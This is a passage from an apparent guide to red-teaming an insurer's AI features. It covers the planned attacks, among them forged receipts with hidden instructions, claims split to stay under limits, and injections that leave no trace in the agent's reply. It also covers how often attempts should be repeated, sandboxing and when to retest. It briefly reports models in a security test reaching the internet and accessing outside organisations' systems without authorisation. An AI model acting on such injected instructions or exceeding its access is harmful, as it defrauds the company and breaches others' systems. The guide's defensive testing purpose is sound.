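| 3 | 2 | The worst outcome, known attacks with small changes, and the safeguard that keeps the feature in this tier |
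| 4 | 0.5 | Whether the four conditions still hold, credentials in the hidden instructions, the spending limit and how output appears on screen |

In tiers 1 to 3, testers choose a damaging outcome for each test and try to cause it. OWASP's *AI security testing* calls this goal-level red teaming, in which testers pursue an objective, such as stealing data, across sessions and by different routes. It also recommends sending crafted requests to the access controls without going through the model.

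| Feature | Outcome the testers try to cause | Direct request that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | It pays a forged claim and no alert goes off | Pay $2,001, or pay into a bank account that isn't the member's |
| Medical-record search | An employee without access sees a marked letter, or a planted allergy appears in an answer | Search the index with that employee's login |
| Coding agent | A harmless marked file appears on a copy of the live site | Publish without a developer's approval |
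| Staff email assistant | Text from a marked email reaches an outside test server | Send mail with the assistant's token |
| Member assistant | One test member sees another's marker | Ask for the second member's record with the first member's token |
| CV screening | An unqualified test applicant gets an interview | Send an invitation without a recruiter's decision |

For the claims agent, the seven days could go as follows:

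1. **Day 1.** Set up the test copy and file honest claims. The limits and alerts have to work normally first, or the testers can't tell whether an attack defeated them or they never worked.
2. **Day 2.** Send the direct requests. The testers also file the same receipt twice and split a $6,000 treatment into three claims, since each part would be within the limit.
3. **Days 3 to 5.** Upload forged receipts, with and without hidden instructions, and revise them according to how the agent responds.
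4. **Day 6.** Repeat the most successful attacks many times and record whether finance would have noticed.
5. **Day 7.** Write up how to reproduce each success, how often it worked and what the testers didn't reach. OWASP treats these gaps as findings in their own right.

The testers should judge success by what happened in the payment system, not by the agent's reply. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on reasoning agents, used a strict version of this rule. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful task, such as adding a backdoor to a program and pushing the changed code to the company's repository. It separately measured whether the agent's final answer mentioned the suspicious text.

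Attackers can hide signs of the attack from that answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. An employee who reads only the email assistant's summary may therefore have no reason to report anything, so the insurer shouldn't count on its staff to detect an attack quickly.

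Automated tools can try more attacks than people can, but they need to suit the outcome being tested. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 23 tools for testing AI systems. Some run a fixed set of prompts, which is convenient but can miss attacks that develop over a conversation. More than half use an AI model to judge the results, and CSET found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgements are. For the insurer, a marker in a server log or an entry in the payment record is better evidence than a model's judgement. A fixed set of prompts may be enough for much of the tier 3 test, but tier 1 needs people who can adapt their attacks.

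### Why one failed attempt isn't enough

The same attack can fail once and succeed the next time because a model's output varies. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effects of repeating attacks and tailoring them to the model, using an agent that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. In a separate test, the strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, so these figures are a poor guide to current success rates, but they show how much a test can miss if it tries each attack only once or uses only standard attacks.

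More recent results show the same problem at much lower rates. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A tester who tried each scenario once could have expected about 0.2 successes, and so would probably have found nothing.

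The average can also hide one weak spot. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. Averaging also gives equal weight to outcomes that differ in severity. CAISI's five tasks, for example, ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The insurer should therefore report a rate for each damaging outcome instead of one average for the feature.

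Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The first point applies less to the insurer's claims agent, because any member can file claims and see the results.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* ran each injection 50 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment so that nothing carried over. That is a reasonable minimum for the best attacks in tiers 1 and 2, but even if all 50 runs fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who files 50 claims a day would have about three of them paid. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Once testers have written an attack, software can repeat it, so the extra runs mostly take computing time.

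The runs should use the feature's normal settings. Developers can make a model's output almost the same every time, which makes tests easier to repeat, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that this hides variation an attacker could exploit. The insurer can report the results using Success@N, a measure from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that gives the share of test cases in which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. Reporting it alongside the success rate per attempt shows both how often an attack works and how much repeated attempts help.

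Even if only one attack in 300 made the coding agent publish a changed version of the members' website, the insurer would have to fix the weakness.

### Safe test conditions

A careless test can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models attempting a hacking exercise during security tests reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

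The insurer therefore sets these conditions before the first attack:

- **Test accounts.** The testers attack only accounts that they created. If an attack opens a second account, that account also belongs to them, and they stop there instead of trying real members' numbers.
- **Marked data.** Invented letters, claims and emails carry markers, so the testers can prove a leak without copying a real record.
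- **Stubbed payments.** A stub is a stand-in for the payment system. It records the request and gives a normal reply, but no money moves. Outgoing emails and interview invitations get the same treatment.
- **A checked boundary.** From inside the test copy, the testers try to reach a live system and an outside address that they haven't approved. Both attempts have to fail. If another company runs the environment, the two companies confirm in writing what it connects to.
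- **Written permission.** Devansh advises getting signed authorisation, agreeing on a channel for reporting critical findings immediately, and destroying the test data afterwards. For the record search, that includes deleting planted letters from the index.

These precautions can make a test less realistic. OWASP recommends using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live feature, and passing attacks through the same filters. The insurer can follow this advice and keep the precautions by replacing only the last step, so that the claims agent's request goes through every normal check and reaches the stub where the bank would have received it. If the team instead gave the test copy a simpler payment tool, a successful attack might not work on the live agent, and a failed attack would be even weaker evidence that the live agent is safe.

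### When to test again

A test result applies to the feature as it was that week. Five kinds of change should send the insurer back to the record.

| Change | Example | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The FAQ bot can now book calls for visitors | Takes it out of tier 4 and ranks it again |
| New data source | The drafting tool connects to the list of members | Takes it out of tier 4 and ranks it again |
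| New model | The supplier replaces the claims agent's model | Keeps its tier and repeats the attacks |
| New audience | Clinics can now question the medical-record search | Checks its exposure and repeats the permission tests |
| Loss of review | Recruiters stop reading low-scoring CVs | Moves CV screening from tier 3 to tier 2 |

A new model can make a feature easier or harder to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust against prompt injection than the previous version, although Anthropic's extra safeguards closed the gap. A company that upgraded without those safeguards could have become easier to attack.

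The insurer should keep every attack that worked and rerun it whenever the model changes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the new model resists all the old attacks, that is encouraging, but a tier 1 feature still needs at least a day of testing with new attacks, because the old ones were written for a different model.

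Some retests should run on a schedule, even without a trigger, because attackers improve even when a feature doesn't change. Devansh suggests automated tests on every model update and a thorough expert test every three or six months. An insurer with 30 tester-days could reserve the six-monthly expert test for tier 1 features and rely on automated tests and triggered retests for the others.

### Signs that the ranking was wrong

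It is easy to misread the test results as a verdict on the ranking. If seven days on the claims agent produce no successful attack, the agent still belonged in tier 1, because its rank came from what it could pay. Twenty flaws in the FAQ bot don't prove that it ranked too low either, if all of them only make it give silly answers. The evidence to look for is damage, access or detection that differs from the record:

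- A direct request succeeds although the record lists that access as impossible.
- The logs show a feature calling a system that its record doesn't mention.
- A low-ranked feature causes a severe incident or a near miss, or a random deep test finds that it could.
- Staff take much longer to notice a problem than the estimate assumed. If finance needs three weeks to spot the forged claims, the loss is $1.5 million instead of $500,000.
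- Reviewers miss seeded errors that they used to catch.
- Nearly every feature is in tier 1, which usually means that the limits for severe damage are too low or that too many fields are still blank.

When one of these signs appears, the insurer corrects the record, runs the feature through the tree again, and looks for other features with the same mistake. If the email assistant turns out to have permission to send mail, whoever installed it may have approved the same permission for other tools. Searching the admin console for that permission will find them faster than another round of tests.
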